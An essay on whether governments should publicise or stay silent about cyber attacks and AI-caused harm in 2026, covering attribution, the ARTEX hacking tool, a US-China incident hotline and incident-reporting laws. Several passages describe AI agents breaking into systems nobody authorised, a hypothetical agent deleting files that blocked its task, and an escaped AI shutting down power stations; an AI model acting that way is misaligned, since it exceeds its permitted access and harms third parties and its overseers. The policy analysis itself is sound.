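In November 2026, people suspected that an attacker had caused a series of technical failures in the United States, including a nationwide grounding of aircraft and a days-long outage of an internal classified network at the National Security Agency. Officials said there was no attacker. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that officials attributed the grounding to router maintenance. Officials and businesses also said that cyber attacks had not caused the agency's outage.

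Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 18 November that there was no information at all pointing to a malign actor, according to Associated Press' *Rubio says there's 'zero' information* (2026). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, relayed a view that AI was the cause, and Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a review by 1 December.

Mullin and Rubio may not have contradicted each other. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported a growing consensus that the outages came from repairs to software flaws that AI had discovered. If an AI tool finds 500 flaws in a month when engineers would normally fix 20, the engineers might rush and some of their fixes might break something. AI would then have caused an outage without any person or machine attacking anything. Someone who heard only that AI was to blame could easily have imagined an attack.

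The suspicion is still understandable. A government hiding an attack would probably blame a technical fault, as the officials do in Sommer and Baram's imaginary power cut, so a true explanation and a cover story would sound alike. Reporters could also confuse attacks with faults. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, counts an incident at the National Security Agency among recent intrusions, while the officials quoted by The New York Times said the outage there was not an attack. It is unclear whether the two reports refer to the same incident.

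Some facts count against a cover-up. Private businesses also said that attacks were not the cause, and a false story would have needed their cooperation. The administration also did not deny every attack in those weeks. On 21 November, President Trump appeared to confirm that hackers had got into an FBI database that police forces use to share information about criminal suspects. But CNN had already reported that breach, so his remark shows only that the administration would admit to an attack once it was in the news.

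Officials did not volunteer everything. On 22 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, went on several news programmes to calm the public. He said cyber incidents had long been part of American life and that the FBI was handling its breach in the ordinary way. Two days later The New York Times reported that hackers had breached a system used by several intelligence agencies, including his office.

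This makes official reassurance less convincing in general. But failing to mention a breach is different from inventing a cause for an outage, and no public evidence shows a concealed attacker behind the November outages. A hidden attack is only suspected, so the outages don't count as tacit non-attribution. A review that compared the times of the failures with the engineers' records of their changes could settle more than further statements would.

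### The breach at the intelligence agencies

Hackers did attack the intelligence agencies' system. It searches public and commercial information, such as social media posts and satellite images, for anything useful to analysts. The breach affected the CIA, Clayton's office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and geographical data. People familiar with the matter said it exposed some unclassified information but put no classified material at risk.

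IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reports that the breach took place several weeks before it became public on 24 November. The agencies may not have discovered it immediately, so they kept quiet for several weeks at most. They did not announce the breach themselves, and the CIA declined to comment. Clayton's office said that critical capabilities had not been disrupted, but it didn't say who was responsible or why it had not spoken earlier.

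Two anonymous people told The New York Times that early signs suggested China, but the same article says that investigators did not know who had done it. CNN's sources left open whether the Chinese government had any part in an intrusion that seemed to come from China. On 27 November, Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) still described the source as unidentified. No official attribution appears to have followed.

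On this evidence, this is a case of uncertainty. If investigators turn out to have been sure by the time the story broke, it would be a case of tacit non-attribution, but the reports suggest they were not.

One early clue to the hackers' identity was their use of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released in July. It is weak evidence, because the tool is open-source and anyone can download it. Microsoft has seen groups linked to China and North Korea using it, some working for states and others for money, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A Chinese security company has since claimed ownership of ARTEX and begun selling a version of it, but Microsoft does not connect that company with the attacks.

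The use of ARTEX points to China only to the extent that Chinese groups are more likely than others to use it, and this evidence weakens as more hackers adopt the tool. Baliga and colleagues would add that hackers elsewhere can use a tool associated with China as a disguise, much as the GRU used North Korean internet addresses in 2018. If AI agents carry out most of the steps, an attack may also leave fewer traces of the operators' working hours and habits at the keyboard, which are among the weaker clues that investigators used to rely on.

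The FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November, 11 days before the breach became public. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* says the warning described how criminals and others were using the tool and which kinds of organisation they had hit. Some officials may already have known of the breach at the intelligence agencies by then, though no report says so. Either way, the warning accused no government and gave network operators information they could act on. Officials in RAND Europe's exercises preferred this sort of practical information to both silence and broad alarm.

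Diplomacy may explain the agencies' silence, as Carson's work would suggest, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that it does. In mid-November Trump was travelling in Asia and preparing to meet the leaders of China and Russia, so accusing Beijing then would have been awkward. Preparing for a summit doesn't always keep Washington quiet, however. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers while the two governments were preparing for one, though it was still about six months away.

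Whatever the motive, the leak amounted to an unofficial accusation against China. The public read that China was the suspect, but no official had to stand behind the claim, and none had committed the government to a response. If the suspicion is wrong, the government has nothing to retract. China had no formal accusation to rebut, but it denied involvement anyway, according to TecnoAndroid's *CIA nel mirino di hacker con l'IA*.

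In 2026 the US government was willing to name Chinese hackers openly when it felt sure of its case. On 26 August the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms. They said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had built and run the platforms, according to *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the statement lacked evidence, and accused the United States of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) reports that Beijing warned Washington against "smearing" it.

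The August announcement makes it harder to argue that the administration was shielding China as a general policy, but the two cases were at different stages. In August officials had enough evidence to get a court's permission to seize the domains, and naming the hackers explained the seizure. In November they were still early in their investigation. Relations with Beijing may also have changed in between, so officials could have adopted a more cautious policy by the autumn.

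### Naming a tool, a country or a group

European governments faced the same kind of attack that autumn and differed in how much they would say about it. On 22 October the European Commission detected an attack carried out with AI tools, which it confirmed a few days later. TecnoAndroid reports that investigators could not determine for certain who was behind it.

Hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on Friday 27 November. The following Monday the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity showed that AI tools had enabled the attack. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026), which reports his testimony, mentions no culprit. Investigations had continued over the weekend, and three days after the attack is too soon to draw any conclusion from the lack of a name.

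Burnham's statement identified the means of attack before anyone had publicly identified the attacker, and this may become common. Signs of AI use can be visible in the first hours, because agents work faster than people and many current ones don't conceal their activity. Finding out who instructed them takes much longer, and until then the public has only "AI" to blame. Carro and Lagnado found that people mostly blame whoever decided to do the harm, but here nobody has told the public who that was. Burnham also used the occasion to call for an international agreement on AI. An attack with a known tool and an unknown attacker suits that argument well, but nothing suggests that he withheld a name for that reason.

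Michalis Bletsas, the head of Greece's national cyber security authority, confirmed that a known Chinese hacking group was behind an attack on the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. He did not name the group. Singapore, by contrast, named a group in 2025 but declined to discuss the country behind it.

Proto Thema's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στα ελληνικά υπουργεία* reports that other sources identified the group as Vapor Panda, which American security companies believe the Chinese state supports. A report by one of those companies, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), had already described an intrusion by the group at a Greek government organisation, which it did not name. The official had confirmed the victim and the attacker's country but not the group. Journalists could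 put the two accounts together, although their strong resemblance doesn't prove that they describe the same intrusion.

The Greek government's spokesman said the authority had found nothing worrying, and the authority said it had dealt with the attempts effectively. But Proto Thema also cites a newspaper report that the ministries had not noticed the breach and a third party had discovered it. If so, Greece learned of its attack from an outsider, as Australia did, and its officials had the same reason to talk about the attacker rather than their own defences.

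Bletsas's wording also stopped short of accusing Beijing, because hackers can be Chinese without working for the Chinese state.

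## Whether silence about AI-caused harm would serve its purpose

People carried out the attack on the Greek foreign ministry, whoever they worked for. An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended, and a government considering silence about such harm has to ask who would notice its restraint. The answer depends on whether a state used the AI to attack, a foreign company's AI agent did something nobody wanted, or nobody controls the AI.

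Carson's theory is about rival states in limited wars. Applying it to harm caused by AI is an inference, because neither he nor the researchers who tested parts of his theory studied such harm.

### A state that attacks with AI

If a country's armed forces use AI agents to shut down a neighbour's ports, all the conditions for mutual silence can be present. The attacking government can notice that its victim is keeping quiet, it can show restraint in return, and both sides may fear a larger war.

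AI may make it harder for states to identify their attackers. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, suggests that AI could lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, or could spread disinformation that hides who carried out an attack. It also suggests that AI could quickly turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the steps at which leaders might otherwise stop. If AI had both effects, publicizing an attack would be more dangerous than it is now, but governments would less often have a confirmed culprit to keep quiet about. The paper presents these effects as possibilities and gives no example of an attack in which either occurred.

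An attacker could also claim that its agents had exceeded their orders, and a victim that wanted to avoid a fight might welcome the excuse. The excuse is weak in law because a state answers for the conduct of its own organs, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) points out. If a military command fields an autonomous system, the state is responsible no matter who or what carried out the act. The victim could therefore hold the attacker responsible in private while accepting the excuse in public, but if the excuse works once, the attacker may well use it again.

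### A foreign company's agent

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose the hospital is American, the AI agent belongs to a Chinese company, and nobody at the company intended the attack.

If a Chinese company's AI harmed Americans by mistake, the Chinese government would have done nothing for the US government to overlook, but silence may still stop Americans from blaming China. International law would rarely treat the company's mistake as an act of the Chinese state, but angry voters may not make that distinction.

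Officials can also blur the distinction between accusing a company and accusing its government. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American AI models, and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The accusation did not stop Washington and Beijing from agreeing, less than three weeks later, to set up a channel for AI incidents. Cooperation would be harder to maintain after an accident that killed patients.

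China could stay silent in return, because American companies' agents also break into other people's systems. Each government might decline to publicise accidents caused by the other's companies, much as countries tolerate some of each other's spies in peacetime. That would be collusion in Carson's sense. It would also carry the moral hazard he describes, but here AI developers would be the ones taking more risks, because a company that expects two governments to hide its accidents has less reason to prevent them.

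### An AI that nobody controls

Carson argues that silence about the pilots in Korea was useful because Moscow could recognise it and reciprocate. An uncontrolled AI may do neither. Generous and colleagues note that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour. They doubt such an AI would respond this way, and think sanctions, legal liability and even force might have little effect on it.

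If threats don't influence the AI, there is no reason to expect silence to influence it either. In the repeated bargain described earlier, the value of the other side's future restraint would be zero, so silence would end as soon as naming the AI brought any gain.

One reason for secrecy applies specifically to AI. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI on the practices defenders use to detect malicious behaviour, and on public discussions of how to counter it. They compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. Their warning justifies hiding detection methods, which is ordinary operational security, but not hiding that the AI exists or who built it.

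Silence could still calm relations between states. If an AI that escaped from an American laboratory were shutting down Chinese power stations, Beijing might suspect a weapon, and Washington would want to avoid a public quarrel while the two governments tried to stop the AI. RAND's players faced a similar problem in Robot Insurgency, where the United States needed China's help to lock down networks. But public silence only works if the two governments are talking privately.

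### The inequality applied to AI

In the inequality given earlier, silence pays if

(pN − pS) × E > B + q × L

The left side is the escalation that silence avoids, and the right side is the net benefit of naming, B, plus the expected harm from exposure. The figures below are again invented. The harm from escalation, meaning conflict between states, is 1,000, and the harm from exposure is 60. The chance of exposure is 60 per cent, twice that in the earlier example, because a company's employees and records can reveal what a foreign government could hide. The expected harm from exposure is therefore 36 in every row.

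| Situation | Chance of escalation after naming | Chance after silence | B | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's agent, which the public sees as a private firm's | 3% | 2% | 50 | 10 | 86 | Name |
| Company's agent, which the public sees as the state's | 12% | 2% | 50 | 100 | 86 | Silence |
| Company's agent, and the public already suspects the state | 12% | 6% | 50 | 60 | 86 | Name |
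| Uncontrolled AI, and only naming it warns other victims | 10% | 2% | 200 | 80 | 236 | Name |
| Uncontrolled AI, and other victims already have a warning | 10% | 2% | 20 | 80 | 56 | Silence |

For the company's agent, silence is better only if naming the company raises the chance of escalation by more than 8.6 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how well people distinguish the company from its government. If they already suspect a deliberate attack, announcing that it was a company's accident could even lower the chance of escalation. The left side would then be negative, and fear of escalation would be a reason to name the company.

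Where silence is the better choice, its advantage is small. With the same inputs, it stops being the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeds about 83 per cent. A company that might confess, as OpenAI did to Australia, could easily raise the chance that high.

For the uncontrolled AI, silence is better only if B is below 44. B is 200 in the first of those two rows because other potential victims learn what to block only when the government names the system. In the last row they already have that information, so naming the developer adds little. The choice therefore depends on whether a government can issue a useful warning without revealing whose AI it is.

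### Reasons to keep quiet

An early accusation may be wrong, and when an AI agent caused the harm, the victim often can't check. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the evidence is split between the victim and the company hosting the model. The victim sees the agent's actions and network traffic, but can't tell from these which company hosts the model or which customer's account is running the agent. The company has that information, but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm.

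In the July attack on Hugging Face, the traffic didn't identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. If an American official had blamed a foreign government on the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the official would have been wrong. This is a strong argument for waiting until developers have searched their records, but it no longer applies once one of them finds the agent.

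Fear of panic is a weaker reason for silence. People can see that a hospital is closed, so withholding the cause doesn't keep them calm for long. In November 2026, Americans suspected an attacker even though officials said there was none.

Imitation is a more serious worry, since a detailed account of how an AI agent broke in could help criminals do the same. But a government can name the developer while withholding the method until operators have fixed the weakness. Criminals might learn from this which company's system can break in, though developers already publish their systems' results on hacking tests.

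Secrecy can also protect an inquiry. Chocron and colleagues, for example, propose tracing an agent by a method that depends on secrecy. An authorised investigator, such as a police force, puts a distinctive string of characters in something the agent will read, such as an odd reference code in a support message. When the agent reads the message, the code passes to the company that hosts the model. The investigator then gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company searches its records for the account that received it.

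A malicious operator might rewrite incoming text to remove strange codes, so Chocron and colleagues also hide the signal in things the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the subject and layout of a web page. Removing those makes the agent worse at its job. In their experiments, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler signals still worked when operators did.

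The company has to keep the investigator's request secret from the operator, so a public accusation could ruin a trace that is still under way. That justifies silence until the trace ends. The method also works only while the agent is active, so it could not have traced the Medicare break-in, which was over long before anyone in Australia knew about it. And the agent must use a model on a company's servers rather than one its operator runs on their own computers.

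The best argument for silence is that governments need developers to cooperate. Most of the records are held only by the developer, which may stop reporting what it finds if it expects to be criticized publicly. Last October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents caused by their agents, and conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

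A government can offer companies something other than secrecy in return for their cooperation. Under Australia's plan, companies that report promptly will probably get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The offer would appeal less to a foreign developer that Australia can't easily penalise.

### What silence would leave in place

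The Soviet pilots in Korea were following Moscow's orders, so Washington's silence about them left no fault in place that could cause the same harm elsewhere. Silence about an AI accident would usually leave such a fault in place.

Suppose the hospital's network failed because the agent had learned to delete files that got in the way of its task. Restoring the files doesn't change what the agent has learned. Suppose 2,000 customers run copies of it, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a similar accident in any month. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one more within the month is about 86 per cent. They may not be, because a faulty update can make many copies fail at once.

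A private warning to the developer might be enough if all copies of the model run on the developer's servers, where it can change or withdraw them. That isn't enough once people have downloaded the model. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and modify open-source models with little oversight. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, which makes delaying a warning especially risky.

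Other hospitals may have had the same agent in their systems without noticing, and they have no reason to look if they haven't heard about the first case. Patients whose treatment suffered can't sue a company nobody has named, and the time limit for suing may run out before they learn that an AI was involved.

Silence also hurts other developers, because they can't test for a failure they haven't heard of. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. They also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Hiding incidents would make these questions harder to settle.

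Lawmakers also need examples. Less than seven weeks after Albanese named OpenAI, his government had accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. A hidden break-in probably would not have produced new rules so quickly. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government released the recommendations without the review's findings, so other countries can copy Australia's proposals but can't check the reasoning behind them.

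The problems that silence causes are the best argument for naming whoever is responsible, but some of them can be solved without doing so publicly. A government can privately tell the developer to repair the fault, and can warn other hospitals what to look for. However, an injured person has to know whom to sue for compensation, and voters need the name to judge whether their government is protecting a company.

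### How an accident becomes a rival's attack

Suppose the agent that shut down the hospital had rented servers in Russia, only because they were cheap. The government learns from the developer that the shutdown was an accident and says nothing. A journalist then discovers the Russian addresses. Legislators call for retaliation, and the government's silence seems to confirm that it is afraid to act.

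The government can still explain what happened, but the explanation sounds like an excuse because officials have already shown that they were willing to hide something. A government that stays silent to prevent escalation may therefore be unable to calm people later by telling the truth.

Other governments can also make this mistake. Baliga and colleagues proved that, in their model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. A power cut caused by an AI accident works like a false alarm if the affected country doesn't know the cause. Their result therefore suggests that a government that learns its own company's AI agent has caused damage abroad should tell the victim quickly, even if neither government tells the public. Otherwise the victim may retaliate against an innocent state, or doubt its evidence when a real attack comes.

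### Telling the other government

The United States and China have agreed to build a channel that could carry such messages. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which describe the same "bilateral communication channel". The US statement uses "super intelligence" in place of the Chinese statement's "AI" because Trump dislikes the term "AI".

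Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A private message could prevent such a misunderstanding about the attack on the hospital. Beijing would tell Washington that the agent belonged to a Chinese company and that nobody had ordered the attack, and would explain how to stop it.

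Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was one likely trigger for a message. He said the main practical obstacle was that a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other.

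The recipient would also have to believe the message. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides AI incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks, but an attacker would have reason to describe an attack as an accident. The developer's records could help show which it was, but they might also reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

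The United States and China have said little about how their AI incident hotline will work. In September, Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) reported that they had not specified its format, the institutions involved or the procedures for responding. By 17 November they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Those positions are compatible with a hotline, which needs far less agreement than a set of rules.

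The channel could also make collusion easier, since two governments could explain an accident to each other without telling the public in either country. A warning from Beijing would protect other American hospitals only if Washington passed it on.

### Telling a regulator

Several governments already require some developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to officials, or soon will.

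| Place | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
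| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A state office that oversees AI developers | 72 hours |
| Australia, proposed | Affected parties, and probably officials | Not yet set |

The duties to report incidents come from the EU's AI Act, California's 2025 law SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of these laws generally requires a developer to tell the public about an incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary. Other developers could learn something from that summary, though possibly many months after the incident.

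These laws also leave out a lot of harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted. A company could comply with that law and still keep such an incident to itself.

Australia's plan is broader. Its third recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", which would include a break-in that nobody had told the agent to carry out. HeadTopics reports that companies would have to inform the affected parties within a set time, so victims would learn of an incident as well as the regulator. ČT24 reports that a new regulator would evaluate AI models independently and could impose large fines.

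Australia's plan to mandate AI breach reporting is not final. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents the duty as decided, but the recommendation that Bot Mutiny quotes is only for the government to "consider" it. The government intends to introduce a bill next year, and parliament could change it.

Reporting harm confidentially to a regulator that can order a repair avoids publicly accusing a foreign state. But the regulator may have its own reasons for silence, like the governments in RAND Europe's exercises that had backed FlowGPT's developer.

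A committee of legislators could check on the regulator in closed session. Malik and colleagues propose a similar check on attacking states, which would have to notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They compared six oversight bodies, including those of Britain, the United States and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way. A government might be able to use the same exclusions if it treated an AI incident as part of an ongoing intelligence operation.

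### Publishing the cause without the culprit

A government can also tell the public what happened without saying who was responsible. It might announce that an AI agent had entered the hospital's network through a flaw in its records software, describe the traces the agent left, and tell other hospitals which update to install. The FBI did roughly this for a hacking tool in its warning about ARTEX.

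The Nyon patrols are an older precedent, since they were to sink attacking submarines whichever country had sent them. Network operators can likewise block an agent by its behavior without knowing who built it. The announcement would also make it harder to blame a rival state, provided it made clear that the evidence pointed to an accident.

Leaving out the culprit is harder with AI than with submarines, because the details that make a warning useful can identify the model, and the model usually identifies the developer. If the government gives fewer details, hospitals may not know what to look for. If it says only that "AI" was responsible, people may suspect whichever company or country they already distrust.

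A government could publish the cause immediately and set a date for naming the developer or explaining why it still won't. That would give investigators time to check the developer's records and engineers time to repair other copies of the AI system. A patient who wanted compensation would have to wait until that date, and if the government still withheld the name, she would need a court order to get it.
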